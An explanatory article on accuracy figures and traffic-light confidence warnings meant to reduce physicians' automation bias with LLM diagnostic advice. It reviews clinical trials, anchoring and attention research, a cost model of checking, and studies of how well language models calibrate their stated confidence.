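# Behavioral nudges for checking AI recommendations: accuracy cues and case-specific warnings

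## What are these cues, and what problem are they meant to solve?

Accuracy cues and case cues are added to the screen on which a person reads an AI model's recommendation. An accuracy cue shows how often the model is right overall. A case cue is attached to one answer, or part of one, and indicates how much scrutiny the answer needs. Researchers have proposed both because people who make decisions with a model's help often accept its wrong answers. The cues don't change the model, and the user still makes the decision. Much of the recent work on them comes from medicine, where a wrong answer that nobody checks can harm a patient.

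A physician using these cues might read a vignette, a short written account of an invented patient, and choose to open ChatGPT's recommendation. Above it is a figure for how often ChatGPT is right on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Beside it are a numeric rating and a traffic light for this patient's recommendation only. If the light is red, she has a reason to go back to the vignette before copying the diagnosis into her answer, though she can still copy it without penalty. Physicians in one arm of a 2026 randomized trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, worked with both cues in this way.

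Behavioral economists call such a change a nudge, meaning a new way of presenting a choice that predictably alters behavior without removing options or materially changing incentives. A canteen that moves fruit to eye level but still sells cake is nudging its customers. The most familiar nudge in AI products is the general warning, a fixed notice that the model can err, like the small line under a chat window. It is weaker than either cue because it gives no accuracy figure and doesn't refer to the case at hand. With an accuracy cue, users also learn how many errors to expect. If the figure is 85% and the physician has 20 similar patients, she should expect about three wrong recommendations, but only the case cue gives her a hint about which three.

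Both cues target automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough scrutiny, even when other information contradicts it. A driver who follows the navigation system past a "road closed" sign shows this bias. The term comes from aviation research on how pilots work with their equipment, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, and researchers later documented the same tendency in people using software that supports clinical decisions.

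In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Wang (2026) names two failures that threaten patients: a physician follows a wrong AI recommendation or dismisses a right one. Suppose the model suggests pneumonia. If the patient has a blood clot in the lung and the physician treats pneumonia anyway, that is over-reliance. If the patient does have pneumonia and the physician rejects the suggestion in favor of a worse idea of her own, that is under-reliance. Appropriate reliance means following good advice and rejecting bad advice, so that both mistakes are rare. This requires some skepticism, which is recognizing that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. At least sometimes it also requires verification, which is checking the answer against another source or her own reasoning, because a physician can doubt an answer without checking it.

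### The 2025 trial in Lahore

Before testing any cue, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences, and his colleagues measured the problem in a trial. Between June and August 2025, they recruited 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course covering what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The trial appeared first as a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and then in the journal *NEJM AI*.

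Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, in random order, using the usual reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, then a widely used model. Twenty-two physicians received ChatGPT's unmodified recommendations. For the other 22, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

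One of them, described in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026), illustrates the difficulty. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that grew worse through the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts the signal from nerve to muscle. The doctored recommendation was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the motor nerves, and it cited an electromyogram, a recording of electrical activity in the muscles. The physicians had received no such test result. A reader who went back to the vignette could have caught the error from either the antibodies or the missing test.

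Participants could choose whether to consult the model, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

The main outcome was a diagnostic reasoning score, which gave credit for more than the final answer. The preregistered plan, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), had each physician list three possible diagnoses per case with the findings for and against them, then name a top choice and up to three next steps. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each came from. The group with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%. The preprint reports an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the top-choice diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted difference of 18.3 points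 (interval 10.0 to 26.6). The plan gave half credit for a reasonable second-best answer, so the top-choice scores are not simply the percentage of correct diagnoses.

The averages probably understate how much a planted error lowers the score of a physician who reads it. Three of the six recommendations in the second group were sound, and some physicians never opened the model's advice. If the two groups did equally well on the three untouched vignettes, the whole raw gap of 11.6 points comes from the other three, and the loss on those is about 23 points. The scores also varied more in the group with planted errors, with a standard deviation of 30.5 points against 19.7 in the other group, which is consistent with this.

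This is a small trial with invented patients in one country, and it has no group without AI. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026), the announcement of a talk, describes the 14 points as a drop relative to unassisted physicians, but according to the registry entry both groups had access to ChatGPT-4o. The trial therefore compares sound advice with partly unsound advice. A 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, which Bihorac also recounts, does have an unaided baseline. In that study, 457 clinicians in 13 US states assessed cases of acute respiratory failure, and their accuracy was 11.3 points lower when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model than when they worked alone.

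### Bad advice, or bad advice from a machine?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu dispute that the Lahore result shows automation bias. They argue that wrong information makes decisions worse whatever its source, and that a colleague's confident mistake would also have lowered the scores. The trial may therefore have measured the ordinary harm of bad advice. They add that physicians would be wrong to conclude from it that they should distrust all of the model's advice.

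An extra control arm could settle the first point. Give a further group of physicians the same vignettes and the same three errors, word for word, and tell them that a senior colleague wrote the advice. If this group also loses 14 points, the machine has nothing to do with it. If it loses only five, the other nine measure an extra deference to the model. (A fourth group, with sound advice under the colleague's name, would be needed too, in case the label by itself shifts the scores.)

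The closest thing to such an experiment is five years old and tends to support the critics. In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine each reviewed eight chest X-ray cases, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half of the participants were told it came from an AI system and half that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. The stated source made no significant difference in either group. Of the internal and emergency physicians, 42% misdiagnosed both cases with inaccurate advice, as did 28% of the radiologists. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it was labeled as AI advice, but relied on it just as much.

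A newer randomized study of internal medicine faculty fits with this. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports that participants adopted recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed the source was an AI or a human specialist. But the news account does not mention wrong advice, so the study provides evidence about deference in general and little about errors.

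On present evidence, the critics are probably right that much of the Lahore effect is not specific to machines. But the advice in the 2021 experiment was a short fixed text, and a current language model writes fluent, assured prose, which may make its errors more persuasive than a label can. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises this as a plausible concern that the studies it covers had not tested directly. The critics' objection challenges the name of the bias more than the usefulness of the cues. A wrong diagnosis is just as bad for the patient if a colleague could have made the same mistake, and a designer can put a signal next to every recommendation a model produces, which nobody can do for informal remarks between colleagues.

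The second half of the critique matters more for design. Half of the recommendations in the error group were wrong, so a physician who ignored the model entirely would have avoided every planted error. Where the model is usually right, the same policy would mean rejecting mostly correct advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), including Rodman, ran a trial in which 50 physicians worked through vignettes with or without a language model, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model on its own scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Clumsy prompting may explain part of that gap, but the result suggests that physicians also passed over a good deal of correct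 advice. Medical Economics reported a similar pattern in August 2026, with performance falling when a human was added to check the work in settings where AI alone did better than humans.

A cue that merely made people more suspicious would push them further in this direction. *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* summarizes Rodman and Zwaan's broader argument that researchers should ask whether the human and the model together do better than the human alone. By that standard, a cue has to reduce over-reliance without causing an equal or larger rise in under-reliance.

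### Why training was not enough

The Lahore trial is one of a growing number of studies. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, concludes that evidence of automation bias in tasks done with generative AI has accumulated since its January 2025 edition. It also notes that the size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. Its main example is a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they held more favorable attitudes toward AI.

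However, people's attitudes toward AI do not always affect whether they follow its advice. In the first experiment of *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them, regardless of what they thought of AI or how reliable they believed the system was.

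Professional experience helps somewhat in resisting wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

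If years of practice do not protect a radiologist, a 20-hour course is unlikely to do so. The Lahore group's earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, tested whether training improves reasoning when physicians have a model available. The 2025 trial then found that trained physicians still make mistakes when the model gives wrong advice. This shows that training left a large problem unsolved, but not that the course was useless, because everyone took it and untrained physicians might have done even worse.

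A course can teach physicians that AI models make mistakes and how to examine an answer, but it ends before they see a particular recommendation, so it can't tell them which ones are wrong. People are also poor at recognizing bad recommendations on their own. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, AI use raised diagnostic accuracy overall, but 26 students got worse. Both those 26 and the 65 who improved rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. Apparently, they could tell that the AI had influenced them but not whether it had helped or hurt. Checking every recommendation takes time, and saving time is much of the reason to consult a model.

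Changing the working arrangement has its own problems. Gaube and colleagues suggested that AI advice might do less harm if physicians received it only on request, but the Lahore trial provided it that way and scores still fell. Bengio and colleagues list other proposals, such as greater personal accountability for decisions and periodic "reliance drills" that test whether employees catch errors, but each requires effort from the whole organization. On-screen explanations require less of the organization, but when the Jabbour study showed clinicians the areas of the X-ray that the model had used, this did little to restore their accuracy.

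Accuracy figures and colored flags are meant to show users, as they make a decision, how far to trust the model, with almost no effort on their part. Courses and explanations don't provide this. The idea has some support from the 2021 X-ray experiment, in which physicians often followed inaccurate advice but were less confident in their diagnoses when they did. Gaube and colleagues suggested that clearly showing the model's confidence might therefore change the decision in cases where the physician already has some doubt.

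## Why would a number or a colored flag change how carefully people check?

The 2026 physician trial calls its accuracy cue an anchoring cue and its case cue a selective-attention cue. Anchoring is a finding from the psychology of judgment, and selective attention is an idea from economics about what people notice and miss. Selective attention describes the case cue fairly well, but it is much less clear that an accuracy figure is an anchor.

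### Anchoring

People's estimates move toward a number they have just considered, even an arbitrary one. In the classic demonstration, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants. They asked each participant whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw a 10 and 45% among people who saw a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

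Tversky and Kahneman explained this as insufficient adjustment. People start at the anchor, move toward a more sensible value and stop too soon. In later versions of the theory, they stop at the first value that seems plausible. Someone who starts at 65 therefore stops at the top of her plausible range, while someone who starts at 10 stops at the bottom of it.

But anchors also work when they are already plausible and there is nothing to adjust. *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (Strack and Mussweiler, 1997) cites an experiment on a house listed at $74,900, in which anchors between $65,900 and $83,900 all moved people's estimates. Strack and Mussweiler proposed a different account, selective accessibility, in which people compare a thing with an anchor by imagining that it has the anchor's value and recalling facts that fit. Those facts then come to mind most easily when people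 make their own estimate.

Strack and Mussweiler tested this on 32 students. Some first judged whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 meters, and others compared it with 25 meters. Half of the students answered about Cologne Cathedral instead. When the next question was about the same dimension, such as height both times, the high and low groups' answers differed by 1.75 standard deviations. When the next question was about a different dimension, such as width, the gap shrank to 0.24, which should not have happened if the number alone caused the effect.

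Neither account is well supported. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, reasoned that if people stop adjusting too soon, they should stay even closer to the anchor when they are in a hurry. In four preregistered studies with 898 participants, time pressure made no detectable difference. The test was imperfect because two of the studies did not produce clear anchoring. But the largest study produced strong anchoring, and its participants were equally biased whether they answered in about 4 seconds under time pressure or about 10 seconds without it. Röseler and colleagues also think other teams have already refuted selective accessibility.

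The anchoring effect is better established than its explanations. Schley and Weingarten pooled 2,601 effect sizes in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* and found an average of 0.825 standard deviations, which stayed large after they corrected for publication bias. They also found signs that the effect weakens or disappears when the number is random, when people see it only incidentally, or when it measures a different dimension from the one being judged.

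### The model's answer as an anchor

When a physician reads ChatGPT's recommendation before making up her mind, the suggested diagnosis is an anchor, even though it isn't a number. If the selective accessibility theory of anchoring is even roughly right, she will ask herself whether the patient could have that disease and notice the findings that fit.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, express this pull in a formula for choosing between two options. In simplified notation:

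final odds = E^α × M^β × P^γ

E stands for the odds that the evidence in the case gives one option over the other, M for the odds that the model's recommendation gives it, and P for the odds the person started with. A fully rational person uses an exponent of 1 for each. Someone who anchors on the model gives its recommendation too much weight, so β, the exponent on M, is greater than 1.

The patient from the Lahore trial can serve as an example, with made-up odds. The physician is choosing between myasthenia gravis and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) and has no initial preference. The findings favor myasthenia by 4 to 1. The model recommends ALS, and because it is right 75% of the time in such choices, its recommendation favors ALS by 3 to 1. If she weighs both properly, the combined odds are 4 to 3 for myasthenia, and she rejects the advice. If β is 2, she treats the model's 3 to 1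 as 9 to 1, so the combined odds are 9 to 4 for ALS, and she accepts the advice.

A physician who has no anchoring bias but wrongly believes that the model is right 90% of the time also arrives at odds of 9 to 4. Nobody could tell from the answers which physician was anchoring on the recommendation and which had misjudged the model's accuracy. An accuracy cue can correct a mistaken belief about accuracy, but not anchoring.

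Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured how much an AI system's estimates influenced 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumor cells. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with the AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimate 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it.

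A weight near one half can be reasonable, since two independent estimates of similar quality deserve about equal weight. The experts' average error also fell with the AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But it is worrying that the experts still moved toward the AI's estimate, though less strongly, on images where it was further from the truth than their own.

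Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often a harmful change of mind coincided with the AI's estimate, using a threshold of 25% tumor cells, the level required for direct DNA sequencing of the tumor. In 38 of 560 assisted assessments (7%), an expert moved from the right side of the threshold to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also lay. In 29 others, an expert moved from the wrong side to the right side, and the AI's estimate was also correct. There were 19 harmful changes with the countdown and 19 without it, but the average error in those cases was 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without. With so few cases, that comparison is only suggestive.

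The study also lacks a group that repeated the task without the AI. An expert who estimates the same image twice will usually give two different numbers, both near the truth. A decent AI's estimate will also be near the truth, so some of the 0.44 would appear even if the experts had ignored the AI. Some of the 38 harmful changes may also be ordinary inconsistency.

The countdown result and Röseler and colleagues' finding that hurry had no effect on anchoring can both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. A pathologist in a hurry has a good reason to rely on an AI estimate that is often accurate, because it saves effort, whereas someone guessing a cat's top speed has little reason to rely on a stranger's example answer, however short the time. On this reading, time pressure made pathologists rely more on useful advice, with bad consequences when the advice was poor, and may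 not have strengthened anchoring in the strict sense. Similarly, Rastogi and colleagues found that online participants given more time per decision were better able to move away from the AI's wrong answers.

### Is an accuracy figure an anchor or a piece of information?

The accuracy cue puts another number on the screen, this time as a remedy. If the figure is true, a physician who had assumed the model was right 97% of the time and now believes 85% has a better idea of how often it is right. This makes the cue different from the anchor in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, where a 65 on an unrelated wheel influenced participants' estimates about the United Nations.

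She has to name a diagnosis and decide whether to reread the vignette, not estimate a percentage. Schley and Weingarten's findings on anchors from a different dimension suggest that a number that worked purely as an anchor would have little effect on those decisions.

A nutrition label is a closer comparison. *Value-based Fast and Slow AI Nudging* (Ganapini, Fabiano and colleagues, 2023) contrasts nudges that trigger quick, automatic reactions, such as frightening pictures on cigarette packets, with "educative" nudges that give people something to reason with, such as calorie counts. The paper's design for an AI assistant uses both kinds. To encourage a quick decision, the assistant shows its recommendation at once, so that users anchor on it. To make users consider how sure they are, it waits for their own decision, then offers its recommendation and discloses its confidence and track record.

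An experiment could separate the effect of anchoring from the effect of information. Researchers would show one group of physicians a figure of 70% and another group 95%, and tell both that a lottery picked the number. They would then ask the physicians how often they think the model is right, and count how often they check its answers. Physicians who treat the figure as information would ignore a random one, so any gap between the groups would be due to anchoring. A variant closer to the Brandenburg Gate study would use the same numbers to describe something else, such as the percentage of hospitals that have bought the software. Two more groups would see the same figures as the model's real accuracy rates, and the effect of information would be how much larger the gap is between these groups than between the lottery groups. Giving people a false accuracy figure alone wouldn't separate the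 two effects, because the figure is information to anyone who believes it.

The meta-analysis suggests that the gap should be small when the numbers are random and measure something other than what is being judged. But the figure in the physician trial comes from a benchmark, and a model can do better or worse on the patients at hand than on test questions. Anchoring in Tversky and Kahneman's sense might still occur if a physician starts from the benchmark figure and corrects too little for that difference.

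### Where attention goes

Information helps only if people look at it, and they can't look at everything. Schwartzstein (2014), in *Selective Attention and Learning*, models a person who pays attention to information only if she already believes it helps predict what she cares about. She can't later recall what she ignored. She reasons correctly from everything else, but she may never notice an important pattern, because the evidence that would change her mind is in what she ignores.

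Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014), in *Learning Through Noticing*, tested the idea on seaweed farmers in Indonesia, who tie strands of seaweed, called pods, to lines in the sea. Nearly all of the farmers had a view on how far apart the pods should be, but about 85% didn't know how large their pods were and wouldn't guess at the best size. Trials on the farmers' plots suggested that their spacing was close to the best but their pod size was far from it. They had been cutting pods of varying sizes every season, so the data they needed had been available to them for years.

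Taking part in the trials did little to change the farmers' methods, since it only gave them more of the kind of data they were already ignoring. They changed their methods after the researchers showed them a summary of the yields from their own plots, broken down by pod size. According to the theory behind the study, a person who is sure that something doesn't matter never finds out how much they lose by ignoring it, so they can lose a great deal even when paying attention would take very little effort.

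A physician may be in the same position. If she assumes that a model cites only test results in the patient's record, she won't look there for the made-up electromyogram in the Lahore recommendation, so she won't learn to look next time. A case cue, like the farmers' summary, points to one place among many where attention would be useful. But the summary reported what had already happened on a farmer's plot, whereas a flag is a prediction about an answer that nobody has checked yet.

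The color makes the flag salient, meaning that it stands out from its surroundings. Tversky and Kahneman observed that seeing a house on fire probably raises a person's sense of the risk more than reading about a fire in the newspaper. A red light beside a recommendation has a similar advantage over a sentence with the same content. But a flag can stand out without being informative. A red light that came on at random would also draw the eye, at least for a while, and a light that was always red would soon stop standing out.

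Researchers who study pilots and other operators had long treated automation bias and complacency (failing to monitor an automated system closely enough) as separate problems. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and explained them with a single model based on attention. Complacency appears when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. They then attend to the manual tasks and miss the automation's failures.

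*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) summarizes the evidence for this view. In eye-tracking studies, operators who missed failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. Operators with several tasks were most complacent when the automation was highly and constantly reliable, but reliability made no difference for those with nothing else to do. Shifting attention away from a reliable system can be rational. When other experimenters moved the automated task to the center of the screen, where operators could hardly avoid seeing it, complacency persisted. A flag beside the answer may also fail if the user sees it but doesn't think about it.

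### When a check is worth its cost

If moving attention away from a reliable system can be rational, it should be possible to say when. Let p be the chance that the model's answer is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss from an error that nobody catches, and c the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With one, it falls to p × (1 − d) × L, but the user pays c. Checking therefore pays when

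p × d × L > c

If an uncaught error takes 100 minutes to fix and a 5-minute check catches 60% of errors, checking saves time on average when the probability of an error, p, is above 5 ÷ (0.6 × 100), or 8.3%. That means checking is worthwhile when the model is right less than 91.7% of the time.

An accuracy cue gives the user the same p for every answer. If the stated accuracy is 90%, p is 10% and she should check every answer, but if it is 95%, p is 5% and she should check none.

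A case cue can change which answers are worth checking. Suppose the 90%-accurate model gives 700 answers and the cue flags 200 of them. Of the flagged answers, 60 (30%) are wrong, compared with 10 (2%) of the 500 unflagged ones. Each check takes 5 minutes. It prevents an average loss of 18 minutes on a flagged answer and 1.2 minutes on an unflagged one.

| What the user checks | Checks | Errors caught | Errors left | Net minutes saved |
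|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| Everything | 700 | 42 | 28 | 700 |
| Flagged answers only | 200 | 36 | 34 | 2,600 |

With the flags, the user skips 500 checks and misses six more errors. If L, the loss from an uncaught error, is more than about 417 minutes, even the unflagged answers are worth checking. The loss from a missed fatal disease is surely larger than that, so a physician can use the flags to decide which answers to check first, but the flags don't justify skipping any.

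With an accuracy cue, improving the model can also lead to more uncaught errors. A user who sees 90% checks all 700 answers and misses 28 errors. If the company improves the model to 95% and updates the figure, she stops checking, and all 35 errors get through. She has still behaved sensibly and saved a great deal of time.

An accuracy cue should change how much users check overall, and whether they check more or less depends on what they believed before. Someone who assumed the model was nearly perfect will check more on learning that it is right 90% of the time, while someone who assumed 80% will check less on learning that it is right 95% of the time. If the user's earlier belief and the stated figure fall on the same side of the threshold for checking, the amount of checking should not change. A case-specific warning can direct checking toward particular answers without increasing the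 total.

The model also accounts for the finding that reliability matters only to busy operators. When operators have nothing else to do, c is close to zero, and checking is worthwhile at almost any error rate. Under pressure, c rises. If a check is equivalent to losing 10 minutes, the threshold rises to 16.7%, so a stated accuracy of 90% no longer justifies checking, but the flagged answers are still well worth checking.

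### How real users differ from the model

Real users differ in how long a check takes them and how much they mind an error, so across a group the amount of checking should fall gradually as the stated accuracy rises, rather than dropping from everything to nothing at 91.7%. Users may also disregard the figure. Rastogi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people failed to match their reliance to an AI system's accuracy.

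Physicians also have their own cues about which recommendations to check. A recommendation that fits badly with the patient's symptoms looks suspicious without any flag, so even a physician who sees only an accuracy figure will check some recommendations more carefully than others. Adding a flag helps her only to the extent that it marks errors she wouldn't have suspected.

The model treats d as fixed, but the recommendation itself can lower it. A physician who rereads a vignette with ALS already in mind may find support for ALS. If that cuts d, her chance of finding the error, from 60% to 30%, the threshold doubles to 16.7%, and a flag that sends her back to the text is half as likely to lead her to the error. The two effects called anchoring can therefore oppose each other, since an accuracy cue might persuade her that a check is worthwhile while the answer she is checking makes the check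 less effective.

Checking can also introduce errors. Suppose that in 2% of cases where the model is right, checking leads the physician to reject the correct answer, which also loses 100 minutes. With a 90%-accurate model, each check then saves an average of 6 minutes by catching errors, loses 1.8 by rejecting correct answers, and takes 5, so checking every answer no longer saves time. Checking only the flagged answers still saves time by a wide margin, which is a reason to expect less under-reliance from a good case-specific warning than from a general rise in suspicion.

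The effort and harm in the formula may also fall on different people. The physician spends the five minutes, and the patient suffers most of the harm from an error. If she weighs only the harm to herself, she will check less than the patient would want, and a more accurate figure won't change that. In an experiment with invented patients, errors harm nobody, but participants may have more time than they would on a ward, so they could check either less or more than they would in practice.

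Finally, the formula assumes that users know p and keep it up to date. Schwartzstein's argument suggests that they often can't, because a person who stops checking also stops learning how often the model is wrong. She may come to treat the 2% error rate in the unflagged group as zero, and she will see few of the errors from which she could learn otherwise.

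## How are the two cues built?

Users who can't learn a model's error rate from experience depend on the display for it, so the designer needs a source for the numbers. In the 2026 trial, the Lahore team took the accuracy figure from ChatGPT's results on medical test questions. For the case-specific warning, the team asked three AI models how confident they were in each recommendation.

### The panel and its color rule

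According to the registry entry for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the physicians used a custom website to read ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations that the researchers had generated beforehand, so nobody got better advice by writing better prompts. When physicians in the control group opened the recommendation panel, they saw plain text. The other group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on "standard medical datasets" at the top of the panel and the recommendation with its colored signal just below.

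Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the mean of the three ratings determined the color of the light. The light was red if the mean was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was at least the benchmark but below 100%, and green only if all three ratings were 100%. The usual safety warning stayed on the screen even when the light was green. The original entry is vague about a mean exactly equal to the benchmark, but a later version on Syfrah (2026), a website that republishes trial records, counts it as orange.

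The registry entry omits the benchmark figure, the names of the datasets and the ratings for the six vignettes. The table below uses made-up ratings and two possible benchmark figures to show how the rule works.

| Three ratings | Mean | Color if the benchmark is 80% | Color if the benchmark is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 85, 60 | 78.3 | Red | Red |
| 100, 100, 40 | 80.0 | Orange | Red |
| 90, 90, 90 | 90.0 | Orange | Red |
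| 100, 100, 95 | 98.3 | Orange | Orange |
| 100, 100, 100 | 100.0 | Green | Green |

With a benchmark of 80%, the light is orange in very different situations. It is orange both in the second row, where one model rates the recommendation as probably wrong, and in the fourth, where all three models give near-certain ratings. The color depends on the mean rating, which doesn't show how much the models disagree. Basing it on the lowest rating would show disagreement better but cause more false alarms.

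### Comparing a confidence rating with a benchmark score

Benchmark accuracy is calculated by counting right answers. A confidence rating is a number a model produces when asked how sure it is, and it may not match how often the model is right. The abstract of *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* calls the number beside the traffic light an "accuracy rating", which makes the two measures seem more alike than they are.

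Comparing them still makes sense. A physician who has just read that ChatGPT is right 80% of the time will expect the recommendation below to be about that reliable. If the ratings are well calibrated, a red light means that this recommendation is less reliable than she expected.

However, comparing an answer with the average doesn't show whether it is worth checking. In the earlier example, a check saved time if the answer's chance of being right was below 91.7%. If the benchmark is 80%, an answer with a 90% chance of being right is worth checking but gets an orange light. If the benchmark is 95%, an answer with a 94% chance gets a red light even though it isn't worth checking.

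The rule can also turn a recommendation red just because ChatGPT did better on a test, even if the advice and its ratings stay the same. For example, three ratings of 90 give orange with a benchmark of 80% but red with a benchmark of 95%. At 99%, nearly every recommendation that isn't green would be red. A fixed threshold, based on the effort a check takes and the harm from a missed error, would avoid this problem.

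The choice of test also affects the color. heise online's *Medicine* reports that GPT-5.2, the successor to the trial's model, scored 94.2% on MedQA, a set of exam-style medical questions, and 88.0 out of 100 on HealthBench, which grades longer responses. A recommendation with a mean rating of 91 would be red if the designer used the MedQA score and orange if they used the HealthBench score.

Marc Succi of Harvard Medical School, who tested 21 models on 29 clinical vignettes, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that many benchmarks use exam-style questions, whereas real care involves uncertainty and changing information. In the trial, the accuracy figure couldn't have matched the physicians' experience, because the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. A physician who trusted a figure of 80% would expect about one bad recommendation in six.

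### How well do models know when they are right?

The rule works as intended only if the ratings are calibrated. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%.

The gap depended on how hard the questions were. Models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right, and most were underconfident on easier science and reading questions. In another task, models guessed a person's age at death and then gave the probability that the guess was close enough. When "close enough" meant within one year, they gave an average probability of 34.2%, but only 9.6% of the guesses were that close. This is a problem for a case cue because hard cases, where a physician most needs a warning,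 get confidence ratings that are too high, and easy ones may get unnecessary red lights.

One of the study's tests resembles the raters' job in the Lahore trial. The models rated answers that somebody else supplied, about half of which were deliberately false, and they were overconfident here as well. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better than ordinary chat models at the age-at-death task, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. Its stated confidence averaged 53.4%, and its guesses had a 53.8% chance of being close enough.

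The same model did badly in another test. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions on physical situations, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. It scored the models' stated probabilities with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better.

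A useful baseline for a case cue is a model whose confidence in every answer equals its overall accuracy. If it is right 70% of the time, its confidence is always 70% and its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. That constant confidence is in effect an accuracy cue, so a case cue should have a lower (better) Brier score.

| Model | Questions right | Brier score | Score if it always stated its overall accuracy |
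|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were two of the trial's three raters. Claude's ratings were somewhat better than giving the same figure every time, and Gemini's were no better. GPT-5, which is closely related to the third rater, did well. The questions were chosen to expose bad calibration and weren't about medicine, so the ranking might differ for diagnoses. Newer models aren't always better. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the two best scores, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also newer than the trial's raters, had by far the worst at 0.367.

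Ratings with a poor Brier score can still be useful, because a model can rate its right answers higher than its wrong ones while setting all the ratings too high. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open geometry conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, state a probability for each, and then try to resolve them. On the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, the probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714, which means that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

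A designer can correct ratings that rank recommendations well but are too high. The raters would first assess several hundred recommendations already known to be right or wrong. If those with a mean rating near 90 are right 75% of the time, the display should show 75% when a new recommendation has a mean rating of 90. The designer can then meaningfully compare the corrected rating with an accuracy figure from the same set of cases. The correction must be based on cases like those the physician will see, because the gap between confidence and accuracy changes with difficulty.

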